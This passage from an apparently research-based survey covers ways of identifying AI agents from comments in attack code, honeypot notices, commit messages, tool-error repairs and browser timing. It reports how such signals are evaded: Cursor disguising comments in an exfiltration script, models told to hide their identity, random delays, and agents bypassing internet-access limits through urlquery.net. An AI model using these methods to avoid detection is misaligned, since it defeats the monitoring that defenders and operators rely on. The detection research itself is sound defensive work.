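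ReliaQuest says that comments written by a model tend to explain what the code does, not why. JADEPUFFER's numbered tests fit that description, but its remarks about valuable databases do not. This may be because an agent that picks its own targets has a choice to explain, while a model that writes a script to order does not. If so, comments that give reasons would be better evidence of an agent than comments that only describe the code, though no one appears to have tested this.

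Roedig, Murphy and colleagues (2026) show in *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware* how such comments get into attack code. They asked Cursor, an AI coding tool, for a shell script that would compress a folder and send it to a server. They didn't mention comments in the request, but the script included explanatory comments, readable variable names and a file name that revealed its purpose. This supports Clark's claim about what models do by default, although it is a single script from a tool that chose its own underlying model.

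Roedig and colleagues expect real attackers to remove these features, and found that one more request was enough to do so. Cursor replaced the comments and names with readable ones unrelated to what the script did, though ChatGPT refused the same request. A detector that only counts comments might still flag the altered script, but an analyst who reads them would be misled.

Roedig and colleagues then had Cursor write six more versions of the script, each designed to escape the text-matching rules that had caught the earlier ones. The text varied a lot, but the scripts behaved largely the same way when run, so they recommend watching behaviour. This is good advice for finding malicious software, but it doesn't help to identify AI-written scripts, because a script that packs up a secret folder and sends it away looks like theft whether a person or an AI wrote it.

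ReliaQuest also expects attackers to clean up comments and formatting, and says that a single sign rarely proves anything. It has more confidence in patterns across a campaign, such as dozens of near-identical payloads in a short time. These patterns are harder to hide without changing how the attack works, though an ordinary automated program could also produce some of them.

### Trent's two positions

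Trent (2026), in *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts*, written in August after both JADEPUFFER reports, is more optimistic about comments. Trent says that model-written comments, reasoning inside payloads and unusual sequences of tools "are becoming reliable signals" of an autonomous agent. Trent bases this on the view that it would take attackers a lot of work to strip out the comments systematically while keeping the agent effective.

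Trent does not measure how much attackers would lose by forbidding comments, and the experiment with Cursor suggests that they would lose little for a single script. But an agent that writes hundreds of payloads may use its comments to keep track of a plan, so forbidding them could make it worse at its task. Even then, the harness could delete the comments before sending the code, without limiting how many the model writes. I therefore expect comments to help detect careless attackers for some time, but not careful ones.

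Trent also created Drosera, an open-source honeypot for websites that applies a much stricter standard. It adds a notice to each page, hidden from human visitors, that asks automated visitors to register through a link with a unique code and send a sentence about what they are working on. If a visitor does both, Drosera treats this as proof that a language model is in control.

Drosera scores automation, control by a language model, and hostility separately. Fast or very regular requests can raise the automation score but never the language-model score, because an ordinary script can be just as fast and regular. The language-model score can rise only if the sender acts on the notice or openly identifies itself as an AI agent.

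Trent's article and Drosera disagree partly because they deal with different kinds of records. The article is largely about code that investigators recover after an attack, while Drosera's records are web requests, which have almost no room for comments. But they also disagree about behaviour. The article recommends searching for failed actions followed within seconds by a refined attempt, and under Drosera's rule no such pattern could identify a language model.

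Drosera's rule seems too strict for a case like JADEPUFFER. Regular timing can't distinguish an agent from a script, but correctly diagnosing an unexpected error also shows comprehension. The project also goes a little too far in claiming proof. A crawler that follows anything resembling a link could request the registration page without understanding the notice, though it probably wouldn't send a sensible sentence about its purpose. A curious person reading the page's source code could do both.

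The method also misses some agents. According to its documentation, Drosera classes an agent that ignores the notice as ordinary automation, and it can't identify agents in old logs because they were never shown the notice. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), an account of later honeypots, points out that developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions. Investigators can look for comments after the event, by contrast, without having prepared anything.

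### Harmless agents that look like intruders

Coding agents in ordinary use can set off security alerts, so even a perfect sign that AI was involved would not be enough to identify an attack. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines alerts from Windows computers where people used coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Over seven days in June 2026, rules against stealing credentials accounted for 56.2% of the blocking alerts these agents set off, counted by the number of machines affected, and rules against running suspicious programs accounted for another 28.8%.

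Many of these alerts had innocent causes. In one case an agent decrypted a web browser's saved credentials in order to automate the browser, and a thief would decrypt them too. Sophos judged this "almost certainly benign" but thought the alert was justified. In another case Codex was trying to download Python from the official Python website. When security software blocked its first method, it tried several variations and then a different tool, which was also blocked.

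Sophos observes that changing methods after a failure used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, but that harmless agents now do it routinely. Clark treats the same kind of behaviour as the best evidence of an agent in the JADEPUFFER case. It is still good evidence of an agent, but the stolen keys, deleted databases and ransom note are what make the malice clear.

The Sophos percentages show how alerts were divided between types of rule, not how likely a harmless agent is to trigger an alert. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* comes closer to such a rate for web traffic. It reports that more than 10% of sessions by AI fetchers and nearly 9% of those by AI crawlers triggered rules meant for malicious bots. Those figures cover only AI clients that declared themselves or that the monitoring could detect, and some of the sessions may have been malicious.

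A company that searches its computers for narrated commands may therefore find mostly the AI assistants its own programmers use. To identify an intruder, it would also need to know which agents it had authorised and what they were supposed to be doing.

### Eight possible agents in eight million attempts

The same search is harder on the open internet, where agents have been rare. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes decoy servers that Palisade Research ran for about three months in late 2024. The servers displayed messages asking language models to enter a made-up command. An ordinary attack script would ignore the message, and a person who obeyed it would need several seconds to read and type. The researchers' own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds.

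The servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts, and 8 of them looked like possible AI agents because they responded to the planted text. Reworr and Volkov thought one of the 8 was most likely a person who had gone along with the message, since the pauses between commands often exceeded ten seconds.

Suppose all 8 were agents, and someone had searched the same records with a detector that caught every agent and had a 0.1% false-positive rate. It would have raised about 8,131 false alarms along with the 8 correct ones, so about one alarm in 1,000 would have been correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in a million.

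In general, if a share $\pi$ of attempts comes from agents, and the detector has true-positive rate $t$ and false-positive rate $f$, the share of its alarms that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)f}$$

The table applies this to a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The middle column assumes a detector that catches every agent. The last column uses the 10.3% detection rate of the cautious code-detection rule described earlier, which also had a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The shares of agents are illustrations, not estimates.

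| Share of attempts from agents | Correct alarms if the detector catches every agent | Correct alarms if it catches 10.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 51% |

No one has published a false-positive rate for identifying AI agents by the narration in attack code, so the reliability of such a detector is unknown. The rate is likely to rise as more human attackers have chatbots write their scripts and leave the model's comments in, since each of those scripts could be mistaken for an agent's work.

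The JADEPUFFER investigation did not face this problem in the same form, because Sysdig already had an intrusion to explain and was not searching millions of attempts for one suspicious line. It had hundreds of payloads and several kinds of evidence from the same attacker. Comments can be useful in that situation even if they would not work as an alarm for all internet traffic.

The dashboard for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* gives a newer count. By December 2025, it had recorded 16,629,593 interactions and 14 possible agents, 3 of which had also passed the timing test. That is still only about one possible agent per 1.2 million interactions, though it may be an undercount because the method misses any agent that ignores the planted message.

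There are signs of much more activity since then. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents between November 2025 and September 2026. The agents used urlquery.net, a web-security service, to get around limits on their internet access, and on three occasions they tried to hack public data providers. The paper links at least some of this activity to groups of agents that earlier reports had attributed to OpenAI, so the figure is weak evidence of how often criminals use agents.

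In December 2026 Amazon described an agent that had attacked one of its honeypots. 林 (2026), in *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令*, a Taiwanese news report, says that the agent took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. It read the descriptions of the decoy's tools in 348 milliseconds, began testing the one that offered credentials within ten seconds and tried five ways of moving the test data. Boero (2026), in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*, adds that it worked almost without human help and made no typing errors. As in the second JADEPUFFER campaign, the reported signs were speed and adaptation, with no mention of commentary.

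Amazon also reported that attacks on AI software rose by 800% between the first and third quarters of 2026, from about 689,000 to 6.2 million. These figures count attacks on AI software whether people or AI carried them out, so they don't measure the growth in attacks by AI.

Calculating a current base rate requires a count of agents and a count of all the attempts they were found among, and none of these newer figures includes both. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) wrote in May that policymakers had almost no empirical basis for judging how autonomous attacks were changing the threat. They also expect agents' signatures to be harder to establish than those of conventional attacks, and not to last as long. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) adds that AI assistance often leaves no visible trace in security records, and that the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher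 than any company can show.

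## Coding agents: commit messages, pull requests and working order

Attacks by agents are rare and hard to count, but coding agents leave hundreds of thousands of public records. Many work openly on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, and most of their users have no reason to disguise them. Researchers can therefore guess which agent made a change and then check the answer, which the JADEPUFFER investigators could not do.

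### Five agents in 33,580 pull requests

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) studied pull requests by OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Ghaleb measured 53 features of each pull request, such as the length of its commit messages and the number of loops in the added code, and dropped 12 that largely duplicated others. Ghaleb then tested whether XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, could identify the agent behind pull requests that were not in its training data.

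The classifier reached an F1 of 97.2%, but this average weights each agent by its number of pull requests, and Codex supplied 65% of them. The F1 was 0.99 for Codex and Copilot, 0.94 for Devin, 0.85 for Cursor and 0.67 for Claude Code, so the unweighted average is about 0.89. Claude Code had only 458 pull requests. The classifier recognised 57% of these and mistook most of the rest for Devin's.

Ghaleb also ranked the features by how much they helped the classifier. The share of multi-line commit messages came first for Codex and Devin, description length for Copilot, bullet points for Cursor, and conditional statements in the code for Claude Code. The ranking doesn't show whether an agent scores high or low on a feature, though Ghaleb initially took it to mean that Codex writes detailed, multi-line messages and that Cursor uses a lot of bullet points.

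A second paper on the same pull requests, Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, reversed both readings. This time Ghaleb measured direction, using a statistic called Cliff's delta:

$$\delta = P(x > y) - P(x < y)$$

Here $x$ is the feature's value in a random pull request from one agent, and $y$ is its value in a random pull request from the others. The result runs from −1 to 1. Codex scored −0.75 for the length of its descriptions and −0.62 for the length of its commit messages, so its brevity distinguishes it from the other agents. Cursor scored −0.52 for bullet points.

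The table sorts each agent's main features by where they come from. A "conventional" commit message starts with a standard label such as "feat:" or "fix:".

| Agent | Habits in prose | Habits in code | Product templates and credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Short titles and descriptions; median commit message of 35 characters | None prominent | Its own name somewhere in the text of 83% of pull requests |
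| Copilot | Long descriptions | Changes spread evenly across files | A first commit called "Initial plan" in 97% of pull requests |
| Devin | Long commit messages, often conventional | None prominent | A headed link to the Devin session |
| Cursor | Plain descriptions with few headings or bullets | None prominent | The name `cursoragent` as committer |
| Claude Code | A summary line and then bullets; median commit message of 231 characters | Many comments | A "Generated with Claude Code" line and a co-author credit |

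Of the five agents, Claude Code writes commit messages that look most like the structured lists in chat replies, while Codex is terse. All five run on chat-trained models, so chat training in general can't explain why they differ. The differences could come from how particular models were trained or from the instructions each product gives its model.

Agents are much harder to identify from their code than from their descriptions and commit messages. On a sample with more equal numbers from each agent, a classifier given only the added code scored an F1 of 0.589, while one given the descriptions and commit messages scored 0.890. Ghaleb notes that in studies of human programmers, code style was instead the strongest evidence of authorship.

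### Why templates matter

A template is text whose wording or format comes from the product. The harness may add it automatically, as with a co-author credit, or instruct the model to write commit messages in a certain way. This kind of tell could therefore remain after the company replaced the model, or disappear if the operator changed a setting.

Operators can already change some of these settings. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace its credit with any text and that Cursor lets them turn its credit off. In Visual Studio Code, the default for crediting Copilot changed in three consecutive releases.

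Template text can also look like a writing habit. A credit takes up its own line, so it turns a one-line commit message into a multi-line one. With credits included, 84% of Devin's messages and 55% of Copilot's had more than one line. After Ghaleb removed the credits and other template text, the figures fell to 28% and 2%. The January study's most important feature therefore partly measured which products add credits to their commit messages.

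In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb removed the credits, the links and template headings, and any remaining mentions of the agent's name. The overall F1 fell only from 0.973 to 0.947. Codex's F1 fell by 0.009 and Copilot's by 0.014, but Claude Code's fell from 0.717 to 0.446. Claude Code's original score was partly circular, because the dataset's creators had used the credit line to identify its pull requests.

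Ghaleb concludes that Codex and Copilot are recognisable from habits they do not control. This seems too strong for Copilot, because some of the text left after Ghaleb's cleaning probably came from a template. Ghaleb counted the phrase "Initial plan" as a habit and kept it, but Horikawa and colleagues treat it as part of Copilot's workflow and remove it. In their data, keeping that phrase and the co-author credits raised a detector's AUC for Copilot from 0.737 to 0.907 on commits matched for size, where guessing would give 0.5.

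Copilot's commits became harder to detect for a time, possibly because one of its templates became less common. Horikawa and colleagues trained a detector on commits from June 2025 and then left it unchanged. Its AUC for Copilot was 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. The share of Copilot messages containing "Initial plan" fell from 26.3% in February 2026 to 8.8% in April, and later recovered. The timing doesn't prove that the template's decline caused the dip in AUC, but a detector that relied on the template would probably have done worse in that period even if nobody was trying to evade it.

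### Telling agents from people

The January study compared agents only with each other. *AgenTag* also compared equal numbers of agent and human pull requests, and reached an F1 of 0.89. However, of the 6,618 pull requests that the dataset labelled as human, 334 contained an explicit sign that someone had used an AI agent.

Agents are much less common than that in most projects. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, some from before coding agents existed. Agents had made 5.9% of the recent commits used to test detectors. The best detector that didn't use the agents' signatures had an AUC of 0.859. It caught about half of the agents' commits, but only 33.2% of the commits it flagged came from known agents, which implies a false-positive rate of about 6%. The real rate could be lower, because some of the other flagged commits may be agents' work that the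 user never credited.

Coding agents' commits can be told from human ones mostly by the length of their messages. In a typical project, Claude Code's median commit message is 73 words long, compared with 10 for humans. A detector given only the message did as well as one also given the code, while one given only the code had an AUC of 0.716.

Horikawa and colleagues then compared agent and human commits from the same project and month, with messages and code changes of similar size. The AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.860 to 0.600. This suggests that an agent told to keep its commit messages short would be much harder to spot, although messages that happen to be short may differ from those an agent was told to shorten. The gap between agent and human messages may also be shrinking because people's commit messages have grown longer since language models became available.

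A detector also has trouble with agents it wasn't trained on. When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of the training data, the word-based detector's AUC for it was 0.524, barely better than guessing. A detector based mainly on length and size reached 0.702. Agents seem to share a tendency to write more, but not a vocabulary that a maintainer could search for.

### How agents go about a task

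Someone who runs a coding agent can also see the order in which it reads files, makes edits and runs tests. Wang and colleagues built LIDAR, a tool to identify a model from this order, mainly so that customers can check whether a provider is serving the model they paid for. LIDAR gives the agent three small repair jobs, each in two versions.

| What the job tests | The job | What changes in the second version |
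|---|---|---|
| Verification | Fix a function that handles blank text wrongly | The request also says to run the tests and report the result |
| Recovery | Run the tests, then fix a function that checks for even numbers | The first test run fails with a temporary error |
| Conflict | Trim usernames and convert them to lower case | One existing test wrongly requires capital letters to stay |

LIDAR records whether the agent checks its work after the last edit, whether it looks into a failed test or just tries again, and whether it follows the user's request or an outdated test. In one example, DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 reread the file after editing. MiniMax M3 looked for other uses of the function, ran the tests and explained itself between steps.

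The six runs produce 272 measurements. LIDAR reached the closed-set accuracies of 91% to 99% described above by comparing these measurements with earlier runs of each model in the same harness. Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the method to measure their effect on accuracy. The full method scored 95.14% in this test. Accuracy fell to 88.19% without the conflict job, 91.67% without the recovery job and 92.36% without the verification job. Using only the first version of each job gave 87.92%, although this also halved the number of runs.

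Of LIDAR's 272 measurements, 58 concern what the agent says about its plans and results, so LIDAR doesn't test working order alone. This narration includes MiniMax M3's explanations, for example. Wang and colleagues don't report how well LIDAR does without those 58 measurements.

*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) avoids the problem by ignoring everything the model writes to the user. It examines 143,209 runs by 125 combinations of model, harness and settings. It summarises each combination with eight numbers, such as the share of actions spent reading files and how often the agent finished without a passing test. These numbers exclude tool names, the number of actions and whether the agent succeeded.

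They then split the software projects into two halves and matched each combination's profile in one half to the closest profile in the other. The match was correct 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% for guessing. Accuracy was almost the same, 85.5%, when they used only the 107 combinations that shared a general-purpose harness, so differences between harnesses can't explain the result. Differences in the tasks might explain some of it, because not every agent had attempted the same ones. In a smaller test, 16 combinations all attempted the same tasks, which covered five programming languages. Matching profiles across languages, using slightly different measurements, was correct 90.3% of the time.

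These profiles reflect more than skill. Badertdinov and Golubev found 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. In 58 of the pairs, the agents differed clearly on at least three of six measures of how they worked. When the researchers compared separate sets of runs from the same agent, this happened less than 1% of the time.

### Chat training or training for coding?

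Coding agents' habit of rereading a file after an edit seems more likely to come from training on coding tasks than from human ratings of chat replies. A reward for passing tests favours whatever sequence of actions leads to working code. People who compare two chat replies may never see the rereading step, so their ratings are unlikely to encourage it directly.

*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) provides some evidence that coding agents can be identified by the order in which they work. The study reduced the runs of ten agents to actions such as searching, reading, editing and testing, and grouped common sequences into larger units. A classifier using these sequences identified the agent 85.7% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Some agents were easy to identify. The Agentless harness, for example, follows a fixed 13-step procedure, so its runs reveal the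 harness whatever the model does. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which shared a harness, were much harder to tell apart.

One of the ten agents used SWE-agent-LM-32B, a Qwen model that its developers had fine-tuned on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet doing coding tasks. Oderinwale compared the two using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where $p$ and $q$ are the frequencies with which two agents take each action and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how varied the actions are:

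$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

A score of 0 means the agents use the same actions equally often, and 1 means they have none in common. The fine-tuned model and its teacher scored 0.250, the lowest of any pair. Models from the same family but different generations scored 0.518. Fine-tuning on coding work therefore seems able to pass on a way of working, even between models from different companies. But Oderinwale didn't test the Qwen model before fine-tuning, so the study doesn't show how much closer fine-tuning brought it to its teacher.

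Changes between releases also look more like the results of training for coding than for conversation. In the general-purpose harness, Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.6 used `sed -n`, which can print selected lines of a file, for 6.9% of its file reads, compared with 58.8% for Opus 4.7. The share of test runs in which the model asked for brief output rose from 22.7% in Opus 4.6 to 96.2% in Opus 4.8. Both habits reduce the unnecessary text the model processes. But companies change many things between releases, so these figures don't show what caused the changes.

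Chat training may still play a part. In the most useful of LIDAR's three jobs, a test contradicted the user, and following users' instructions is a central aim of chat post-training. Training for coding is the better explanation for most of these choices, but it is unproven because none of these studies ran a base model on the same tasks.

### What an operator can change

Oderinwale introduces a language for describing sequences of actions, which developers can use to search or score old runs. In one example, Oderinwale scored existing runs against two descriptions of good practice. The first rewarded testing before and after edits, and the second rewarded going from edits to submission without repeated tests. Claude 4 scored 0.200 on the first and 0.692 on the second, while GPT-4o scored 0.562 and 0.399. Oderinwale suggests using such scores as rewards in training. The study did not try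 this or any other way of changing the agents, so it does not measure how far such training would move an agent's fingerprint.

Changing the harness has a large effect. Oderinwale found a divergence of 0.533 between runs of Claude 3.5 in two harnesses, more than twice the gap between the fine-tuned model and its teacher. This is an extreme case, however, because one of the harnesses, Agentless, follows a fixed procedure. In a more ordinary comparison by Badertdinov and Golubev, Opus 4.7 used the harness's own editing tool for 37.0% of its edits in the general-purpose harness and 92.4% in Claude Code.

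Changing a single setting can change an agent's order of work. When Badertdinov and Golubev ran Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, it reviewed its changes after the final edit in 12.7% of runs at the lowest reasoning effort and 66.8% at the highest they tested. They did not check whether a profile made at one setting would still identify the model at the other.

Wang and colleagues came closest to testing concealment. They told six models to hide or alter their identity, and LIDAR still identified every run correctly in one harness. In another, its accuracy fell from 97.22% to 91.67%. However, the instruction covered only what the models said about themselves, not how they worked. The researchers left deliberate imitation of another model, through instructions or fine-tuning, to future work.

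Credits and links are the easiest tells to remove, since a setting or a short script can delete them. One standing instruction would probably prevent long or heavily structured commit messages. Ghaleb suggests putting it in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of project instructions that Claude Code reads, but did not test this. Code comments should be about as easy to disguise, since Cursor readily disguised those in a malicious script when asked.

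An agent's way of working would be harder to hide with an instruction. An operator can tell an agent to run the tests before it finishes, but that changes only a small part of the evidence. In LIDAR, the most informative group of related measurements typically supplied 10% to 12% of the evidence for a correct identification, and it took 25 to 31 groups to reach 80%. Switching to an unfamiliar harness might work better, because LIDAR needs earlier runs from the same harness. Someone able to train the model could also fine-tune it on another agent's runs, as the developers of SWE-agent-LM-32B did for a different purpose. That might make it work like the other agent, but no one has tested whether it would fool LIDAR.

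## Shell commands and browser actions: identifying a model from little or no prose

Researchers identified coding agents largely from the commit messages, descriptions and comments they write. An intruder's scanning commands and a shopping agent's clicks contain almost no prose, but researchers can still identify the model from these records because models differ in how they handle errors, how long they pause and where they click.

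### A hundred attacks by the same model

A fingerprint is useful only if a model behaves similarly from one run to the next. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) measured how much attacks vary by having each of four models attack the same decoy server 100 times. The server had three weak points: a web shop whose database accepted commands from visitors, a remote-login service with an easy password, and a file server that let anyone in and held a list of credentials.

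| Model | Distinct strategies in 100 runs | Fully successful runs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 98 | 56 | Used up its 25 steps (23 runs) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 69 | 25 | Declared the attack finished too early (52 runs) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48 | 85 | Rarely failed |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28 | 61 | Overloaded servers at Anthropic cut it short (39 runs) |

GPT-4o mini almost never attacked in the same way twice, so a rule matching the exact sequence of an earlier attack would miss nearly all its later ones. Claude's low figure is harder to interpret. Erdem mistakenly ran it at a temperature of 1.0, while the other models ran at 0.3. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token is, so a higher setting should make runs more varied. But the overloaded servers ended 39 of Claude's runs early, and short runs have fewer opportunities to differ.

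Some individual choices were more stable than whole sequences. GPT-4o mini attacked the file server first in 82% of runs and Qwen did so in 63%, while Claude and Gemini started with the web shop. Erdem doesn't explain the difference, but the instructions listed the web shop first and the file server last, so Claude and Gemini may have followed the instructions more closely. A first move is also weak evidence on its own. If an investigator knew that the attacker was equally likely to be GPT-4o mini or Qwen, seeing it attack the file server first would raise the probability of GPT-4o mini from 50% to only 57%.

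Qwen tried credentials it had found on the file server on the login service in 57% of runs. GPT-4o mini did this in 49%, and Claude and Gemini never did. Qwen had access to its whole history, while the other three had access to only about the last five exchanges, which might explain why Qwen reused the credentials. That difference can't explain why GPT-4o mini also reused them when Claude and Gemini did not. Erdem suggests that GPT-4o mini's longer runs may have helped.

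The harness influenced all of these runs. It instructed models to move on if they repeated themselves or stayed in one phase too long. It also required every response to contain the model's reasoning, a command and the name of the current phase. All four models therefore had to narrate their attacks, but the harness ran only the command, so the narration would not appear in the victim's records.

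Researchers can also easily mistake a technical fault for a trait of the model. Of Claude's 1,135 requests to Anthropic, 91 failed because the servers were overloaded, and an early draft of the study counted these failures as safety refusals. A classifier trained on those runs might have learned to identify Claude from the failed requests.

### Failed tool calls and their repair

*AgentTrace* is meant for a customer who suspects that a provider has secretly replaced the advertised model, and it works by deliberately provoking errors. The customer asks the agent to copy an awkward string exactly into a tool's input. One such string is an identifier with an invisible character (a zero-width non-joiner) before the number 892. The tool accepts only valid JSON, a strict format for structured data, so a small copying mistake can produce an error. The harness shows the agent the error, and the agent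 tries again.

The type of first error depends partly on the *tokeniser*, the component that divides text into tokens before the model processes it. Different model families often divide the same string in different places. If $B_i$ and $B_j$ are the sets of positions where two models' tokenisers divide a string, the distance between them is

$$D = 1 - \frac{|B_i \cap B_j|}{|B_i \cup B_j|}$$

A distance of 0 means the divisions are identical, and 1 means they have none in common. Across the study's test strings, two models' failure rates tended to differ more when the distance was larger (rank correlation 0.54). The tokeniser therefore seems to matter, but it leaves much of the difference unexplained.

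Models that share a tokeniser often make the same first error, so *AgentTrace* also looks at what they do next. The 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 share a tokeniser, and when given the identifier above, both often inserted a line break that JSON doesn't allow. The smaller model tended to shorten the string, which caused another error, and then got stuck retrying. The larger one more often rewrote the line break in a form that JSON accepts.

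The method describes these repairs with a Markov chain, in which the probability of each repair depends on the one before it. Let $E$ be the result of the first attempt and $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n$ the repairs that follow. The probability of this behaviour from model $M$ is

$$P(E \mid M)\,P(r_1 \mid E, M)\prod_{t=2}^{n}P(r_t \mid r_{t-1}, E, M)$$

The researchers estimated these probabilities from practice runs of each candidate model. To identify a new agent, they chose the candidate under which its behaviour was most probable, adjusting for length so that long series of failed repairs didn't dominate the result. This method doesn't require an agent to repeat an earlier sequence exactly, which is useful because Erdem's attacks varied so much.

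The main test used GPT-4o and five open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The researchers told the open models to claim to be GPT-4o and conceal their real identities, then compared several ways of identifying the six models.

| Evidence used | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Writing style | 29.6% |
| How predictable each candidate model finds the text | 52.6% |
| First result only | 66.8% |
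| Repairs, ignoring their order | 77.0% |
| First result and repairs in order | 96.0% |
| Random guessing | 16.7% |

Judging by its scores, the writing-style classifier accepted the false claim to be GPT-4o in about two-fifths of the trials with open models. *AgentTrace* accepted it in almost none. Before the repairs were added, accuracy at telling apart two sizes of model from the same family was no better than guessing. The repairs raised it to 93% for the Llama pair and 97% for the Qwen pair. Overall accuracy was 96.0% with 50 test strings per trial, 92.8% with ten, and 65.2% with one.

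Accuracy also stayed above 94% when the system prompt told the agent to deny its identity or to produce only raw JSON. The method still worked well when the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.8. However, these prompts didn't tell the agent how to handle errors. An instruction to stop after the first failure would remove the repairs, which were the only evidence that separated models with the same tokeniser. Software between the model and the tool could also help hide the model by removing invisible characters or correcting the JSON, as the paper acknowledges.

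*AgentTrace* is better suited to checking a supplier than to investigating an intruder. An investigator would have to persuade a hostile agent to copy strange strings into a tool, and would need practice runs of each candidate model in the same harness. The test covered only six fairly old models, none of them fine-tuned to hide its behaviour.

The evidence it uses has little to do with assistant habits. Developers choose a tokeniser before chat training begins, so differences in how models divide a string can't come from that training. Chat training might affect how a model repairs its errors, but both Llama models had been through it and still behaved differently, more likely because they differ in size and so in ability.

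### Clicks and pauses

A website operator usually can't see an agent's tool calls, but can record what the agent does on the page. Lugoloobi and colleagues gave 14 models two sets of questions to answer using Wikipedia and two sets of shopping tasks on Amazon. All the models used the same harness, which showed them screenshots of each page. A script recorded their clicks, scrolls and key presses, and the researchers summarised each session with 41 measurements.

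The paper's headline F1 of 96% is its highest, for Seed-2.0-Lite on one of the Wikipedia tasks. The average F1 across all 14 models was between 72.6% and 79.4%, depending on the task, compared with about 7% for guessing. The lowest score for any model was 45.4%, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on a shopping task.

A short visit reveals much less. The average F1 was 27% after the first ten recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100.

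How well a model answered one set of Wikipedia questions had almost no correlation with how easy it was to identify, so the classifier wasn't simply sorting models by ability. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model specialised for using screens, answered only 2.7% of the questions correctly but had an F1 of 90%, while Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% correctly and had an F1 of 69%.

The most useful timing measurements were how much the pauses varied, the average time between clicks and the delay before the first action. Adding random delays sharply reduced the original classifier's accuracy, but retraining largely restored it. The retrained classifier relied more on where the agent clicked, how often it clicked links and how often it pressed keys such as Enter or Tab. Random delays would therefore help an agent hide only until the website operator had collected delayed sessions and retrained the classifier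 on them.

These pauses include the time a server takes to run the model, so the classifier might have been recognising the server. To test this, the researchers ran three open models on two different serving programs, then trained a classifier on sessions from one program and tested it on the other. Its F1 was between 80% and 85% using timing alone, and between 70% and 73% using only the other measurements, compared with about 33% for guessing. Changing the serving program therefore doesn't erase the differences. But the researchers didn't vary the type of processor or the server's location, and either could change the timing. The failures in Erdem's experiment suggest that heavy demand could too.

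Lugoloobi and colleagues also tried to hide the identities of four models by instructing them all to begin with one concise search, check the results in order and avoid revisiting pages. The F1 of a classifier trained on ordinary sessions fell from 91.7% to 44.3%, but a classifier trained on sessions with these instructions reached 95.5%. The models evidently still differed in how they carried out the instructions.

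### Unfamiliar models, websites and harnesses

Those are all closed-set scores. For an open-set test, Lugoloobi and colleagues left each model out of the training data in turn and checked whether the classifier could flag that model's sessions as unfamiliar. The AUC was above 0.60 for most models, where guessing would give 0.5. The highest was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on one of the Wikipedia tasks.

On three of the four tasks, the classifier did worse than guessing at flagging Seed-2.0-Lite, the model in the headline result, as a model it hadn't been trained on, with an AUC as low as 0.38. It tended to score Seed-2.0-Lite's sessions as more familiar than sessions from models it had been trained on. A website operator who had never recorded Seed-2.0-Lite could therefore easily mistake it for another model, even though it is one of the easiest to recognise once the operator has examples.

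Fingerprints also depend heavily on the setting. The table shows what happened when the training and test sessions differed in one respect.

| Difference between training and test sessions | Average F1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% to 79.4% | About 7% |
| Another set of tasks on the same website | 41.1% to 55.9% | About 7% |
| Another website | 26.0% to 29.7% | About 7% |
| Another harness, with six models | 9.9% to 21.4% | About 17% |

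A classifier trained on sessions from one harness was almost useless on sessions from the other. This may be partly because the second harness, Browser Use, gave the models the page's text as well as screenshots, which could change how they navigated. A classifier trained and tested on Browser Use sessions identified the six models with an F1 of around 80%, about as well as one trained and tested in the first harness. A classifier trained on sessions from both harnesses scored between 73.8% and 80.8% on each.

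A large website could collect sessions from all the common harnesses and keep its classifier up to date. Retraining on all 14 models took about three seconds, so most of the work would be gathering the examples. Someone investigating a single attack with an unknown, custom-built harness would find it much harder to identify the model.

### Telling browsing agents from people

Unlike Lugoloobi and colleagues' study, *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) included human visitors. It compared 56 students with seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, and the open-source programs Browser Use and Skyvern. Both groups booked flights, shopped and took part in a forum on a website built for the study.

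A classifier that used typing, scrolling and mouse movements told the seven agents and the people apart with an F1 of 99.9%. One that used browser properties, such as screen size and installed fonts, reached only 82.2% because several agents ran in identical browsers. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one of the seven agents.

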